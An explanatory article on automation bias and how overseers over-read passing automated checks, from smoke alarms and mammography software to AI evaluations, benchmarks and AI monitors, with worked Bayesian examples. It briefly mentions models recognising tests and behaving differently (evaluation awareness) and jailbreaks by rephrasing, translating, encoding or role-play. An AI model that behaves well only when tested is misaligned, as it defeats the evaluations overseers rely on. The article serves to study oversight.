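# Automation bias and passing automated checks: when overseers take an all-clear to cover more than was tested

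## What is a passing signal, and when is it over-read?

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on an automated system's output instead of looking for information and weighing it oneself. Psychologists began studying it under that name in the 1990s, using simulated flying tasks in which people could miss a fault because no warning came on. It can occur wherever people rely on automated checks, including in the companies and public bodies that now test AI systems. Much of the difficulty arises when a check finds nothing, because the person relying on it then has to decide how much that result shows.

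If a household smoke alarm stays silent all night, the silence is no evidence about carbon monoxide. That gas has no colour or smell, and the Minnesota Department of Public Safety's *Smoke and carbon monoxide alarm tips* gives a carbon monoxide alarm as the only way to detect it. If the smoke alarm's battery is flat, the silence is hardly evidence about smoke either.

A check can miss a hazard because the hazard is outside its coverage or because its detection rate is too low. Coverage is the set of hazards, conditions and versions of a system that the check's makers built and validated it to test. The detection rate is the share of hazards within that coverage that the check catches. The buyer of an alarm can read much of its coverage off the label. *Will a Smoke Detector Detect Carbon Monoxide?*, a guide from the insurer Farmers, explains that a combination alarm carries one standards number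 for smoke (UL 217) and another for carbon monoxide (UL 2034). A flat battery ruins the detection rate but doesn't change the coverage. To keep the detection rate up, *CO Alarms*, from the US Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC), recommends new batteries every year and a test every month. New batteries won't make a smoke alarm detect carbon monoxide, so the household needs another sensor for that.

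A check often covers less than the name of the hazard suggests. CPSC recommends smoke alarms on every level of a home, outside the sleeping areas and inside each bedroom, because one alarm in the kitchen is a weak check on a fire two floors up. A software test covers only the version tested, so a test run in March does not cover the June update, even if the update is small.

### Passes and how people over-read them

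A passing signal (a pass, or an all-clear) is the output of an automated check that has raised no objection. It takes several forms.

| Form of the pass | In ordinary life | In the checking of AI systems |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Silence | A smoke alarm that does not sound | A monitor that flags none of the steps an AI system has taken |
| Green mark | A green lamp on a control panel | A tick beside a piece of AI-written code after the automated tests have run |
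| Verdict | "No threat" on a luggage scanner's screen | A "safe" label from a program that sorts AI outputs |
| Score on the right side of a line | A blood-pressure reading under the limit | A score below the level at which a developer has promised extra safeguards |

Silence is the hardest of these signals to interpret, because a broken alarm is as quiet during a fire as a working alarm is when there is no fire. A green mark usually shows at least that the check ran. To interpret a score, the reader also has to know whether a high or a low result is a pass. A high score is good on a mathematics test but is a fail on a test of whether a model can help someone build a weapon.

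People over-read a pass when they treat it as evidence about hazards the check doesn't cover, or as stronger evidence about covered hazards than the detection rate supports. Someone who keeps running a faulty boiler because the smoke alarm is quiet makes the first mistake, since the alarm isn't designed to detect boiler faults. Someone who smells burning but goes back to bed because the alarm is quiet makes the second, since the alarm is designed to detect smoke but can miss it. A more sensitive smoke sensor might prevent harm in the second case, but it wouldn't help in the first.

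Relying on a pass is often sensible. Working smoke alarms halve the risk of dying in a home fire, according to the Minnesota Department of Public Safety, and staying up to check for fire instead would be impractical. An overseer over-reads a pass when they are more confident that the hazard is absent than is justified by the check's coverage, its detection rate and how common the hazard was to begin with. People can also rely on automated checks too little. *On the Relation Between Reliance and Compliance in an Aided Visual Scanning Task* (Wiczorek, Meyer and Guenzler, 2012) reports an experiment that resembled luggage screening, in which participants gave the automated cues too little weight and would have scored better by simply following them. Over-reading therefore has to be established case by case, and a general distrust of automated checks would not solve it.

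### Automation bias, reliance and complacency

The idea of automation bias comes from a research programme that Linda Skitka, a psychologist at the University of Illinois at Chicago, ran in close collaboration with Kathleen Mosier of NASA's Ames Research Center. Human error had played a part in many air accidents, and the aviation industry and its regulators had responded by automating more of the work of flying. In *Automation*, her final report to NASA on the programme, Skitka argued that aids meant to remove human error may instead create new kinds of it. Because the aids are usually right, following them is a mental shortcut that usually works, but like other shortcuts, it fails when people apply it indiscriminately.

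Skitka and Mosier distinguished two kinds of error that can result. An omission error is missing a problem because the automated aid did not flag it. A commission error is following a wrong automated recommendation or alarm without checking it against other information, or despite information that contradicts it. In one of their simulated flying tasks, an aid signaled when a gauge entered its red zone. Participants made an omission error if they missed a red-zone reading that the aid had not flagged, and a commission error if they followed a prompt from the aid that the gauges contradicted.

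Over-reading a pass leads mainly to omission errors, so evidence about commission errors bears on passes only indirectly. But a "safe to release" verdict on a dangerous product is both a failure to flag a problem and a recommendation to act, so the error of a manager who follows it could be classed as either type. "Omission error" is the better label because the unflagged problem is what matters for a pass.

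Joachim Meyer, a researcher on warning systems, drew a parallel line between two responses to a warning system. In the terms of Meyer (2004), in *Conceptual issues in the study of dynamic hazard warnings*, compliance is acting when the system sounds, and reliance is refraining from action while it is silent. Take a cockpit light that warns of ice in the carburettor, which can stop the engine. A pilot who acts when the light comes on is complying. A pilot who does nothing about ice because the light is off is relying. On Meyer's analysis, as Wiczorek and colleagues set it out, the two responses should rest on different probabilities: compliance on the chance that a hazard is present given an alarm, and reliance on the chance that no hazard is present given no alarm. (Real users do not keep them so neatly apart, and frequent false alarms can weaken reliance as well.)

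Meyer uses "reliance" in a narrower sense than the everyday one, and the term does not imply blame. Reliance is also far more common than error. A night-shift supervisor may rely on a silent monitor a thousand times before there is anything to miss, so the absence of omission errors shows little about whether the reliance was justified.

Complacency, a related idea with its own research literature, means too little monitoring of a system that the operator believes to be reliable. The simplest way to distinguish it from automation bias is to ask what the person did with the other available information. An engineer who stops opening the logs because the monitor has been right all year is complacent. If the engineer opens the logs, sees something odd, and still accepts the monitor's green mark, that is automation bias despite adequate monitoring. Skitka's research programme tried to draw much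 the same distinction for commission errors, between people failing to look for further information before they act and people noticing it but discounting it in favour of the automated source.

Complacency and automation bias are hard to separate in practice. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* joins them in a single model and treats them as different manifestations of overlapping phenomena, with attention central to both. That seems right, especially for omission errors. A missed fault looks the same in the results whether the operator never looked at the gauge or looked and thought nothing of it, unless the experimenter also recorded where the operator looked.

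Over-reading a pass means believing that it covers more than was tested. A hurried supervisor may know that a monitor misses one hazard in five and still not check for hazards. That supervisor is monitoring too little, which may end badly, but has not over-read the pass.

### Checks on AI systems, and who reads the results

Passes now guide decisions about general-purpose AI models. These models write text and code, answer questions and increasingly act as agents that carry out long computer tasks with little human involvement. An AI evaluation tests such a model's abilities or behaviour, usually before release, and yields a score or a verdict. A benchmark is an evaluation with a fixed set of tasks, so that anyone can compare models' scores. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) gives hard multiple-choice questions, software problems and simulated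 office work as examples. Other evaluations are more improvised. In red-teaming, people act as attackers, search for inputs that make the model misbehave, and change their approach as they learn about the model.

A capability threshold is a level of dangerous ability, fixed in advance, at which a developer promises to act. For instance, a developer might promise to tighten security, control access and monitor use in real time if tests show that a model could give novices meaningful help with biological or chemical weapons. Under the version of OpenAI's framework that Bengio and colleagues summarise, a "Critical" rating commits the company to halt further development until its safeguards meet the matching standard. A result below the threshold counts as a pass, and major decisions can therefore depend on whether a result falls above or below it.

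An AI monitor is an automated system that watches an AI's inputs, reasoning, outputs or actions while the AI is in use and flags some of them. The monitor may itself be an AI model. It nearly always passes something simply by not flagging it. An agent can take thousands of steps in a day, and a supervisor who opens only the flagged ones has accepted the monitor's all-clear on the rest, perhaps without noticing that this was a decision.

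Developers see these results first and base their release decisions partly on them. Governments also base some decisions partly on evaluations. Outside evaluators and auditors run their own tests or review the developer's. Laws such as the EU's AI Act and California's SB 53 require developers to share information about risks in some cases, so some of it reaches regulators. Users mostly depend on the model card or system card, a document in which the developer describes how it trained and tested the model and what limitations it knows of. Developers keep much of what they learn from internal evaluations to themselves, so readers who are less involved in the testing can usually find out less about what it covered.

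Bengio and colleagues caution against both forms of over-reading, though in different terms. On coverage, they say that evaluations miss risks that arise when a model is used in new domains or for novel tasks. On detection, they say that red teams often miss bugs, particularly when their access or resources are limited, so finding no risk does not show that the risk is low. AI testing also has a complication that smoke alarms lack. Models can increasingly distinguish tests from real use and behave differently when tested, which is called evaluation awareness. A model that behaves well only when tested can pass an otherwise sound test for the hazard in question.

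Developers do not always treat a lack of proof of danger as a pass. In 2025, several announced that new models had set off early-warning alerts, or that they could not rule out that further evaluation would show the models had crossed a threshold, and they applied stronger safeguards as a precaution.

### Automation bias in official documents

The *International AI Safety Report* is also the most authoritative current summary on automation bias. Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist at the Université de Montréal, chairs it, and more than 100 experts guided the 2026 edition, including nominees of over 30 countries and international organisations. In the section on human autonomy, Bengio and colleagues define automation bias as relying too much on automated outputs while discounting contradictory information. Their glossary defines it more loosely, as relying on automated systems without sufficient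 scrutiny of their outputs. The looser definition fits passing checks better, since people who over-read a monitor that raised no alarm often have no contradictory information to discount because they never looked for any.

They report that automation bias in aviation and task monitoring has led people to miss problems an automated system did not flag, and to act on its incorrect advice. Those findings concern conventional automation. For AI, they cite studies of highly automated tasks and of AI-assisted decisions, including medical diagnosis, and they judge that evidence from tasks with generative AI has grown since the previous edition in January 2025. They give no single figure for the size of the effect, which appears to vary with the task, the interface and how accountable people are for their decisions.

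In a randomised experiment, 2,784 participants annotated material with the help of suggestions labelled as coming from an AI system. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when doing so took extra effort, and when they had a more favourable attitude to AI. The experiment concerns commission errors, in which people accept a wrong suggestion. Someone relying on a silent check has no suggestion to disagree with, so the result can't be assumed to apply to passes.

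Article 14 of the EU AI Act, on human oversight of high-risk AI systems, calls on providers to deliver those systems in a way that enables overseers to remain aware of a possible tendency towards "automatically relying or over-relying on the output". *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) notes that this is the only psychological bias the Act names, and calls this surprising because overseers are probably subject to others. The wording plainly fits a green mark or a "safe" verdict, but it less clearly fits the absence of an alert from a monitor, which an overseer may not think of as an output.

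Official bodies recognise the bias, but that doesn't establish whether overseers over-read passes, or by how much. Counting missed problems isn't enough to find out, because tired and hurried people miss problems even without automation. Researchers have to establish what the check covered and how often it caught what it covered, then compare this with what people concluded from the pass. Even clear results from simulated cockpits might not apply to people who review AI systems, because the coverage of their checks is harder to state and the model may detect that it is being tested.

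## How much assurance can a passing result give?

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability with new evidence, gives the chance that a hazard remains after a pass. The calculation uses the prior p, the chance of a hazard before the check; the detection rate d; and the false-alarm rate f, the share of hazard-free systems that the check flags.

A system with a hazard passes if the check misses it, so hazardous passes make up p(1−d) of all systems. A sound system passes if it causes no false alarm, so sound passes make up (1−p)(1−f). The chance of a hazard after a pass is the hazardous passes as a share of all passes:

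p(1−d) / [p(1−d) + (1−p)(1−f)]

Suppose 5% of systems contain a hazard, and the check catches 90% of hazards and gives a false alarm on 5% of sound systems. Of 10,000 systems, 500 are hazardous, and 50 of those pass. Of the 9,500 sound systems, 9,025 pass. A hazard is therefore present in 50 of the 9,075 systems that passed, or about 0.55%, which is roughly a ninth of the original 5%.

The result depends heavily on p. If half of all systems were hazardous, the same pass would leave a 9.5% chance of a hazard. A pass from this check divides the odds of a hazard (the chance that one is present divided by the chance that it isn't) by 9.5, whatever they were before. That divisor is (1−f)/(1−d), so a high detection rate alone does not make a pass strong evidence. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, a preprint from a security company's research lab, illustrates this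 with attack campaigns against AI models. If a campaign breaks 90% of unsafe models but also 85% of acceptable ones, its failure to break a particular model divides the odds that the model is unsafe by only 1.5. If it breaks 10% of acceptable ones, the divisor is 9.

### Adding coverage

The calculation so far assumes that the check covers every hazard. If it covers only a share c of them, it catches those at the rate d, while the rest trigger it only by accident, at the same rate f as sound systems. The chance that a hazard triggers the check is then cd + (1−c)f instead of d.

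With c at 40%, that chance is 39% rather than 90%. Of the 500 hazardous systems, 200 have a hazard that the check covers, and 20 of those pass. The other 300 have a hazard outside its coverage, and 285 of those pass. That makes 305 hazardous systems among 9,330 passes, or about 3.3%. A reader who assumes full coverage will calculate 0.55%, about a sixth of the true figure.

Because 285 of the 305 remaining hazards are outside the check's coverage, a better detector would help very little. Raising the detection rate d to 100% would lower the share of passing systems with a hazard from 3.3% to 3.1%, whereas extending coverage to 60% and leaving d unchanged would lower it to 2.4%. Hazards outside the coverage were present in 3% of systems before the check and are present in slightly more than 3% of those that passed.

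Of the four inputs, c is the hardest to estimate. A developer can estimate d by planting known faults and counting how many the check catches, and f by running the check on sound systems. Estimating c is usually a matter of judgement because it requires a view about hazards that nobody has tested for. The 40% here is only an illustration.

### When to look anyway

A remaining chance of 3.3% isn't in itself a reason to search by hand. A search is worthwhile when the remaining chance of a hazard, times the chance that the person would find it, times the loss that finding it would avoid, exceeds the cost of searching. Meteorologists use a closely related rule, the cost–loss scenario, to decide whether a forecast makes bad weather likely enough to justify paying for protection. *The Boy Who Cried Wolf Revisited* (Roulston and Smith, 2004) modifies this scenario to study false alarms.

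Suppose the person is certain to find any hazard that is there, and that finding it avoids a loss 100 times the cost of looking. Looking then breaks even when the remaining chance of a hazard is 1%. At 0.55%, the expected saving is about half the cost, so the person should not look, but at 3.3% it is more than three times the cost, so the person should look.

Two supervisors who see the same green mark and follow the same rule can therefore reach opposite decisions. The one who assumes full coverage and skips the search has started with the wrong c, even though the reasoning from the pass to the decision is sound. If coverage had been complete, skipping the search would have been right. A wrong d can cause the same mistake.

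This fits Meyer's normative analysis of warnings, which works out how an ideal decision-maker should respond to them. *Maximal benefits and possible detrimental effects of binary decision aids* (Meyer and Kuchar, 2020) sets out the mathematics using signal detection theory. In the model, a person has some evidence of their own, such as a gauge reading or a smell, and acts if its strength passes a threshold. That threshold depends on how common the hazard is and how serious the consequences of false alarms and misses are. An alarm from the aid should lower the threshold, and silence should raise it.

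When the check raises no alarm, a person should multiply their threshold by (1−f)/(1−d), the same number used to divide the odds. In the example, someone who assumes full coverage will demand evidence 9.5 times as strong as they would without the check. With the true coverage of 40%, the multiplier should be only about 1.6. They will therefore dismiss evidence up to six times as strong as what should make them act. Meyer and Kuchar point out that the gap between the right thresholds after an alarm and after silence depends only on the quality of the aid, so better eyesight or higher stakes won't correct this error.

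How much someone relies on a pass should also depend only on how often passes are right. In the full-coverage example, slightly more than half of the alarms are false (475 against 450 true ones), yet a pass is right more than 99% of the time. It is a mistake to distrust the passes because the alarms are so often wrong, but people do. In the experiment by Wiczorek and colleagues, the all-clear was right 90% of the time. Participants relied on it when 95% of the alarms were right, but showed no measurable reliance on it when only 75% were.

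### Clean runs and the rule of three

Often nobody knows d, and the only evidence is n trials without a failure. If the trials are independent and the true failure rate is r, the chance of seeing no failures is (1−r)ⁿ. Setting that chance to 5% and solving for r gives about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3. This gives the rule of three, which says that after n trials with no failures, one can be 95% confident that the failure rate is at most about 3/n.

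Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) explained the rule to fellow surgeons in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, when some were reporting series of keyhole operations with no deaths. They applied it to published series in which no patient had lost a limb or died from an injury to a major blood vessel. The highest risk still compatible with the data ranged from 0.4% to 12%, depending on the series. A series of about 25 patients is too small to rule out a 12% risk, but that doesn't show the operation is that dangerous.

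Kaur applies the same arithmetic to AI models. AdvBench is a public set of 520 harmful requests for testing whether a model refuses. A model that refuses all of them has a failure rate of at most 0.57%, or about one in 174, at 95% confidence. A model that fails once in 1,000 requests would still get a perfect score 59% of the time, so a perfect score is only weak evidence against a failure rate that low. But a model that fails once in 100 requests would get a perfect score only 0.5% of the time. Kaur therefore concludes that safety benchmarks can give good evidence about common failures but very little about rare ones, and rejects the view that they are close to worthless.

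A release decision requires more trials when more is at stake. Kaur describes a regulator who thinks a model is equally likely to have a given failure rate or half that rate, and who judges an unsafe release to be 100 times as bad as a needless delay. If the higher rate is 1%, the regulator needs 915 clean trials before release, and if it is 0.01%, about 92,000.

These figures hold only if the trials are independent. Test-makers often write many prompts as variations on a few templates, and a model that refuses one variation will probably refuse another. If each template has 25 variations, even a weak correlation (0.1) between results from the same template means that 520 prompts give only about as much information as 150 independent ones, by Kaur's approximation.

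The count also includes only failures that somebody noticed. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical reviewers, tells them to ask how thorough the detection methods were when a trial reports zero events. If the program grading a model's answers recognises only 60% of the harmful ones, the upper bound on the failure rate after 520 prompts with no detected failures rises from 0.57% to nearly 1%.

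However many trials are run, the bound applies only to cases like those in the sample. If a model fails only on a kind of request that users often send but the test almost never includes, it can pass every trial and still fail often in use. Kaur compared the wording of AdvBench and another benchmark, HarmBench, with about 9,000 real user queries. Prompts within a benchmark were more than three times as similar to each other as they were to the queries. That comparison covers only ordinary use. The benchmarks may be closer to real attacks, as their designers intended, but Kaur knows of no large public collection of real attacks to compare them with.

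Repeating the test has the same limitation. The table extends the worked example to several consecutive passes, under the generous assumption that each run has an independent chance of catching a covered hazard.

| Passes in a row | Chance of a hazard if coverage were full | Chance of a hazard with 40% coverage |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 5% | 5% |
| 1 | 0.55% | 3.27% |
| 2 | 0.058% | 3.08% |
| 3 | 0.006% | 3.06% |

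After three passes, a reader who assumes the test covers every hazard underestimates the chance that the system has one by a factor of about 500. The true chance can't fall below 3.06% however many times the system passes, because systems with an uncovered hazard pass just as often as sound ones. If the test always gives the same result on the same system, the second and third runs add no information, even about the hazards it covers.

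A second test that looks different may not widen the coverage either. *Independent Verification Paths Are Not Independent (2026)* describes a data pipeline for a satellite catalogue in which two computations, written in different programming languages, had to agree before a figure was published. They agreed on seven published counts, but three were wrong, one by more than a factor of four. Both had imported the same list of constants, which contained a misreading of the catalogue's status codes. Comparing the results could have exposed a coding slip in either program but not an error in the definitions they shared.

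### Systems tuned to pass

A detection rate of 90% describes the hazards used to measure it. Once developers start changing a system in response to the check, the remaining hazards are no longer a fair sample of the original hazards.

In the earlier example with full coverage, suppose developers rework every flagged system and resubmit it until it passes. Suppose also that half of the reworks on hazardous systems remove the hazard, while the rest remove only whatever triggered the check. The check flags 450 of the 500 hazardous systems, so 225 become safe and 225 stay hazardous but now pass. With the 50 that passed the first time, 275 of the 10,000 finished systems are hazardous. That is 2.75%, five times the 0.55% a reader would calculate from the published detection rate.

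Every finished system has passed the check, including all 275 hazardous ones, so the check detects none of the hazards in finished systems. Testing did reduce the share of systems with a hazard from 5% to 2.75%, but only through the genuine repairs. A reader would have to know how many repairs were genuine to know how much assurance the final pass gives.

Training an AI model to refuse particular wordings is like making a cosmetic repair. Kaur calls this behavioural safety and contrasts it with structural safety, in which the model avoids the harm however someone phrases the request. A model can have the first without the second, and published attacks have succeeded by putting a request in the past tense, translating it, encoding it or presenting it as role-play.

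Developers can measure d directly by running a test on a model known to have the dangerous ability. Kaur reports that they often build such models but almost never publish the resulting detection rate. Even that rate would overstate d for a model that behaves differently when it recognises a test (evaluation awareness).

The check's detection rate may also be an artefact of the samples used to measure it. Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, a mainly conceptual preprint on AI in software security, cites work by Ding and colleagues on a model that detects vulnerable code. The model scored 68% on a widely used benchmark, on a measure that combines the share of flaws caught with the share of alarms that are right. After the researchers removed duplicated and mislabelled samples, it scored about 3%. Anyone who had put the original score into Bayes' rule would have taken a pass from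 that detector as substantial evidence, although it provided almost none.

### Adding a human check

A common response to an imperfect check is to have a person look as well. Suppose the machine misses 10% of hazards and the person, working alone, misses 20%. If their misses are unrelated, 2% of hazards get past both. But suppose the hazards the machine misses are also hard for people, and the person misses 80% of them. Then 8% of hazards get past both, four times as many, even though the machine and the person each have the same overall miss rate as before.

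Ghanem gives the general formula, using the case of one program that writes code and another that checks it. The chance that a flaw escapes is the product of the two average failure rates plus their covariance, which measures how much the two tend to fail on the same cases. For the machine and the person above, the product is 2% and the covariance adds 6 percentage points.

The look-or-skip rule should therefore use the person's success rate on hazards the machine has missed, which is 20% here, rather than their overall rate of 80%. If there is a 3.3% chance of a hazard, and missing it would be 100 times as bad as the effort of looking, a person who finds 80% of the remaining hazards should look, and one who finds 20% should not. The break-even rate is about 31%. An organisation that knows only its reviewers' overall accuracy can't tell whether their success rate on the remaining hazards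 is above or below that.

Even when a person and a machine don't share blind spots, the person may add little if the machine is much better. Meyer and Kuchar measure a detector's sensitivity by how far apart, in standard deviations, its readings are when a hazard is present and when it is absent. Combining a machine at 2 with a person at 1 gives 2.06, and combining a machine and a person who are both at 1 gives about 1.3. These are upper limits that assume the two have unrelated information. Meyer and Kuchar expect smaller gains in practice because people and aids often receive much the same information.

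Separately written programs can fail on the same inputs, a well-established problem in software. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents (2026)* recounts a 1986 experiment by Knight and Leveson in which programmers independently wrote versions of the same program, and the versions failed together significantly more often than expected by chance. AI systems showed a similar pattern on *ClinEdge (2026)*, a set of 32 difficult medical cases. All seven systems failed the same 11 cases, and pairs of systems had the same result, pass or fail, 74.4% of the time, compared with the 66.8% expected if their failures were unrelated. The set is small and its cases are unusually hard, so the effect may differ in size on routine work.

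There is less evidence on people and machines together, and much of it comes from breast screening. *Complementary Vulnerabilities (2026)* cites Jiang and colleagues for the claim that lesions that are hard for radiologists are also hard for AI. In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, an AI system read the images first and a radiologist second. The radiologists missed cancer 45 times, and the AI had also missed it in 32 of those cases. That looks like a large overlap, but judging whether it exceeds chance would require the AI's miss rate on the cancers the radiologists found.

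*An Exploration of Discrepant Recalls Between AI and Human Readers* suggests that AI and human readers have some different blind spots. In 26 cancer cases where their readings disagreed, the median size was 9 mm for the cancers the AI missed and 21 mm for those people missed. Human review could help considerably in cases like these. But because the researchers selected only cases where the readings disagreed, they left out every cancer that both had missed, so the result can't show how common shared misses are.

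The overlap may also depend on whether the person sees the machine's verdict before forming a view. Someone who does is no longer a separate source of evidence, and Ghanem hypothesises that their misses then coincide more with the machine's. A reviewer who would have found a hazard unaided may miss it because the machine missed it.

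## Do people miss more when an automated check stays silent?

When an automated check fails to flag a hazard that it covers, the person relying on it often misses the hazard too. The hazard may have been hard for anyone to see, so the miss alone doesn't show that the check's silence did any harm. Researchers also need to test people who face the same hazard without the check. If those people miss it less often, the check probably caused the extra misses.

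According to Meyer and Kuchar's analysis, when a useful check stays silent, people should require stronger evidence of a hazard before acting. Even an ideal user would therefore miss some hazards that they would have caught alone. Added misses are a sign of reading too much into the silence only if people rely on the check more than its detection rate justifies.

### Six events without a warning

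The first of the five studies in Skitka's report to NASA tested whether omission errors are more than the lapses of attention that people have on any monitoring task. Eighty students each completed eight simulated flights of just over eight minutes on a desktop computer. They used a joystick to keep an aircraft symbol on a moving target and had to press a button whenever a gauge entered its red zone or the aircraft passed a marked point on a map. Half had an automated aid that announced these events. The aid stayed silent for six of the 100 events and gave a wrong instruction for another six.

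Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events, or 41%. Students without it missed 0.18 of the same six, or 3%. Any button press counted as noticing the event, even the wrong one, so these were complete misses. (Skitka's discussion puts the aided group's accuracy on these events at 65%, which would mean that they missed 35%. The mean of 2.44 fits the other totals in the report, and the 65% doesn't.)

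The experimenters warned the aided students that the aid might fail to detect events, and told them that the gauges and the map were always right. Asked afterwards how reliable the aid had been at announcing events, the students put it at 81% on average, when the true figure was 94%. Going by their answers, then, they don't seem to have overestimated how reliable the aid's silence was. They thought it missed about one event in five, yet they watched the gauges too little to catch the ones it missed. An estimate on a questionnaire may, however, differ from what someone assumes during a flight.

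The size of the effect is less certain than its direction. Unaided students caught 97% of the six critical events but only 82% of the 88 events that the aid announced correctly to the other group. The six seem to have been unusually easy to catch without the aid, which left more room for performance to drop with it. The degrees of freedom in the statistical test also suggest that only 64 of the 80 students entered this comparison, and Skitka doesn't explain why. The task also ran on a desktop computer, and students lost nothing by missing a gauge.

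Skitka's second study had no group without the aid, so it can't add to the comparison, but it did show how much people vary. Of 144 students, about half made no omission errors at all, while the average was 1.85 out of six. Adding a second crew member made no significant difference, although the second person was also busy with a sheet of multiplication problems. Neither did telling students about omission errors beforehand. (The other three studies used written scenarios to investigate commission errors.)

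Skitka also mentions a companion study at NASA Ames, in which pilots flew a simulator in two-person crews. Automation bias was a problem there too, so it isn't confined to students. The study had no pilots flying alone for comparison, so it can't show whether a second pilot helps.

### Cancers that the computer left unmarked

Skitka chose which events her aid would miss. In real use, automated checks and people often miss the same difficult cases, so when people miss many of the cases a check missed, the difficulty of those cases could be the entire reason.

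Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues at City University in London studied this problem in computer-aided detection (CAD), software that marks suspicious areas on a mammogram for a human reader to examine. Their 2004 paper, *Effects of incorrect computer-aided detection (CAD) output on human decision-making in mammography*, examines how often readers fail when the software fails. An earlier clinical trial of the same tool had produced too few failures to answer this, so they assembled 60 cases, 30 of them cancers. The software had missed 20 of the 30 cancers, compared with about a third of cancers in the trial. It had left nine of the 20 with no marks at all and had marked the other 11 only in the wrong place.

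Twenty readers who judged the set with the software's marks recalled 52% of the women with cancer for further tests, compared with 76% for readers using the software in the trial. To find out whether harder cases explained the difference, Alberdi and colleagues gave the same films, without the marks, to 19 other readers, who recalled 68%.

| Type of case | Recalled by readers with CAD | Recalled by readers without CAD |
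| --- | --- | --- |
| Cancer, correctly marked (10 cases) | 81% | 90% |
| Cancer, marked only in the wrong place (11) | 53% | 66% |
| Cancer, unmarked (9) | 21% | 46% |
| Normal, marked (12) | 8% | 13% |
| Normal, unmarked (18) | 6% | 12% |

The largest gap was on the unmarked cancers, where readers with CAD recalled fewer than half as many as readers without it. All 20 readers with CAD missed two of these cancers, though six of the other readers caught one and four caught the other. Difficulty explains part of the low scores. After six experienced readers had reviewed the cancers, the researchers judged that six of the cancers were probably undetectable on a mammogram. When those were excluded, readers with CAD recalled 33% of the unmarked cancers and readers without it recalled 54%.

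This study is weaker evidence that a silent aid misleads experts than people often assume when they cite it. Alberdi and colleagues planned the second group only after seeing the first group's results, so they couldn't assign readers to the groups at random. Qualifications don't obviously explain the gap, since 12 of the 20 readers with CAD were radiologists, compared with six of the 19 without. A more serious problem is that the readers with CAD recalled fewer cases of every type, including cancers that the software had marked correctly. In four of the table's rows, their odds of recalling a case were roughly half those of the other group, and for unmarked cancers they were about a third. Without the six doubtful cancers, the ratio for unmarked cancers rises to about 0.4, which is close to the ratios in the other rows.

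A group that was more reluctant to recall anyone would produce much of this pattern. The software may have caused the reluctance, since 27 of the 60 cases carried no marks, but the study can't establish that the missing marks on a particular film made readers miss the cancer on it. Better evidence for that comes from the earlier trial, in which the same readers judged each case with and without CAD. Alberdi and colleagues re-examined those data and found that readers who were unsure about a normal case moved closer to "no recall" when they had CAD. These readers seem to have taken the absence of marks as reassurance. The designers didn't intend it to be used that way, though the reassurance was correct in these cases.

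It is also doubtful that the readers gave the missing marks too much weight, given what they knew. All 20 had taken part in the trial, where between one in 12 and one in four of the unmarked cases in each set were cancers. In the new set, one in three were. The researchers disguised the change so that readers would behave as they had before. Only ten readers returned the final questionnaire, and four of them thought the software had missed the same proportion of cancers as in the trial. A reader who gave the missing marks the weight that the trial had justified would have missed more cancers in this set.

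### Which readers lose by it

On average, the software had not significantly changed the share of cancers or the share of normal cases that readers in the trial recalled. Povyakalo, Alberdi and colleagues (2013), in *How to discriminate between computer-aided and computer-hindered decisions*, asked whether that average hid opposite effects. The data suited the question because each of 50 readers had judged the same 180 cases twice, in random order, with and without CAD.

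The difficulty of each of the 60 cancers was the share of readers who missed it unaided. A reader's skill was the share of cancers they recalled unaided minus the share of normal cases they recalled unaided. A regression model estimated the chance of recall, with and without CAD, for each combination of skill and difficulty.

For the 44 less skilled readers, CAD raised the recall rate on the 45 easier cancers by 1.6 percentage points, or about 32 more correct decisions out of nearly 2,000. For the six most skilled readers, it lowered the recall rate on the 15 hardest cancers by 14.5 points (95% confidence interval 3.4 to 25.7). Those six had recalled 40% of the hard cancers without CAD, so the loss is substantial, but it amounts to only about 13 decisions out of 89. The software had correctly marked just four of the 15.

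This would make sense if a silent check can harm skilled readers most, because they could have caught what it missed. The analysis gives only weak support for that. Povyakalo and colleagues set the cutoffs for "skilled" readers and "hard" cases after seeing from the model where the effects were, which tends to exaggerate differences. Readers chosen for their high unaided scores had probably also been lucky, so they would be likely to score lower the second time with or without CAD. Povyakalo and colleagues discount this explanation because skill was not significantly correlated with the share of cancers a reader recalled, but the correlation fell only just short of significance.

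More importantly, the harm wasn't greatest where the software stayed silent. Povyakalo and colleagues found no significant effect when they looked only at the cancers the software had failed to mark correctly. The steepest fall in their model, from a 71% chance of recall to 28%, was for a highly skilled reader with a moderately hard cancer that the software *had* marked correctly. Something about using the software may have hurt the best readers, but missing marks can't explain that fall.

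### When the experimenter chooses what the machine misses

Researchers can get around the problem of difficulty by inventing the machine's verdicts. Bernstein, Atalay and colleagues (2023), in *Can incorrect artificial intelligence (AI) results impact radiologists*, showed radiologists 90 chest X-rays, half of them with lung cancer, in four sessions at least a month apart. In the first session, the radiologists worked alone. In the other three, they saw a result of "Normal" or "Abnormal" for each image, supposedly from a different AI program each time. One of the researchers had in fact chosen the results and made 12 of them wrong, labelling four cancers "Normal" and eight healthy patients "Abnormal".

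Working without the AI, the radiologists missed the four mislabelled cancers an estimated 2.7% of the time. When the AI labelled these cancers "Normal" and the radiologists believed its result would stay in the patient's file, they missed them 33.0% of the time. The rate was 26.7% when they believed the result would be deleted. It was 20.7% in the last session, when they again believed the result would stay on file, but the program also drew a box around the suspicious area in every image it called abnormal.

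The same people could almost always see the same cancers when nobody told them the image was normal. The order of the sessions probably doesn't explain the increase in misses, since having seen the images before should, if anything, have made the cancers easier to find. The study is therefore better evidence than the mammography work that a machine's all-clear can cause misses. However, the all-clear was a stronger signal than silence, because a label appeared on the image and the experimenter read it aloud.

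The differences among the three AI conditions are much less certain. The analysis excluded one of the six radiologists, who had seen through the cover story. The other five each read four images, which makes 20 readings per condition, so the difference between 33.0% and 20.7% comes to two or three readings. Keeping the result rather than deleting it made no statistically significant difference to misses, although it significantly increased false alarms on the healthy patients, from 80.5% to 86.0%. The box significantly reduced misses, but the session with the box always came last, when the radiologists were seeing the images for the fourth time.

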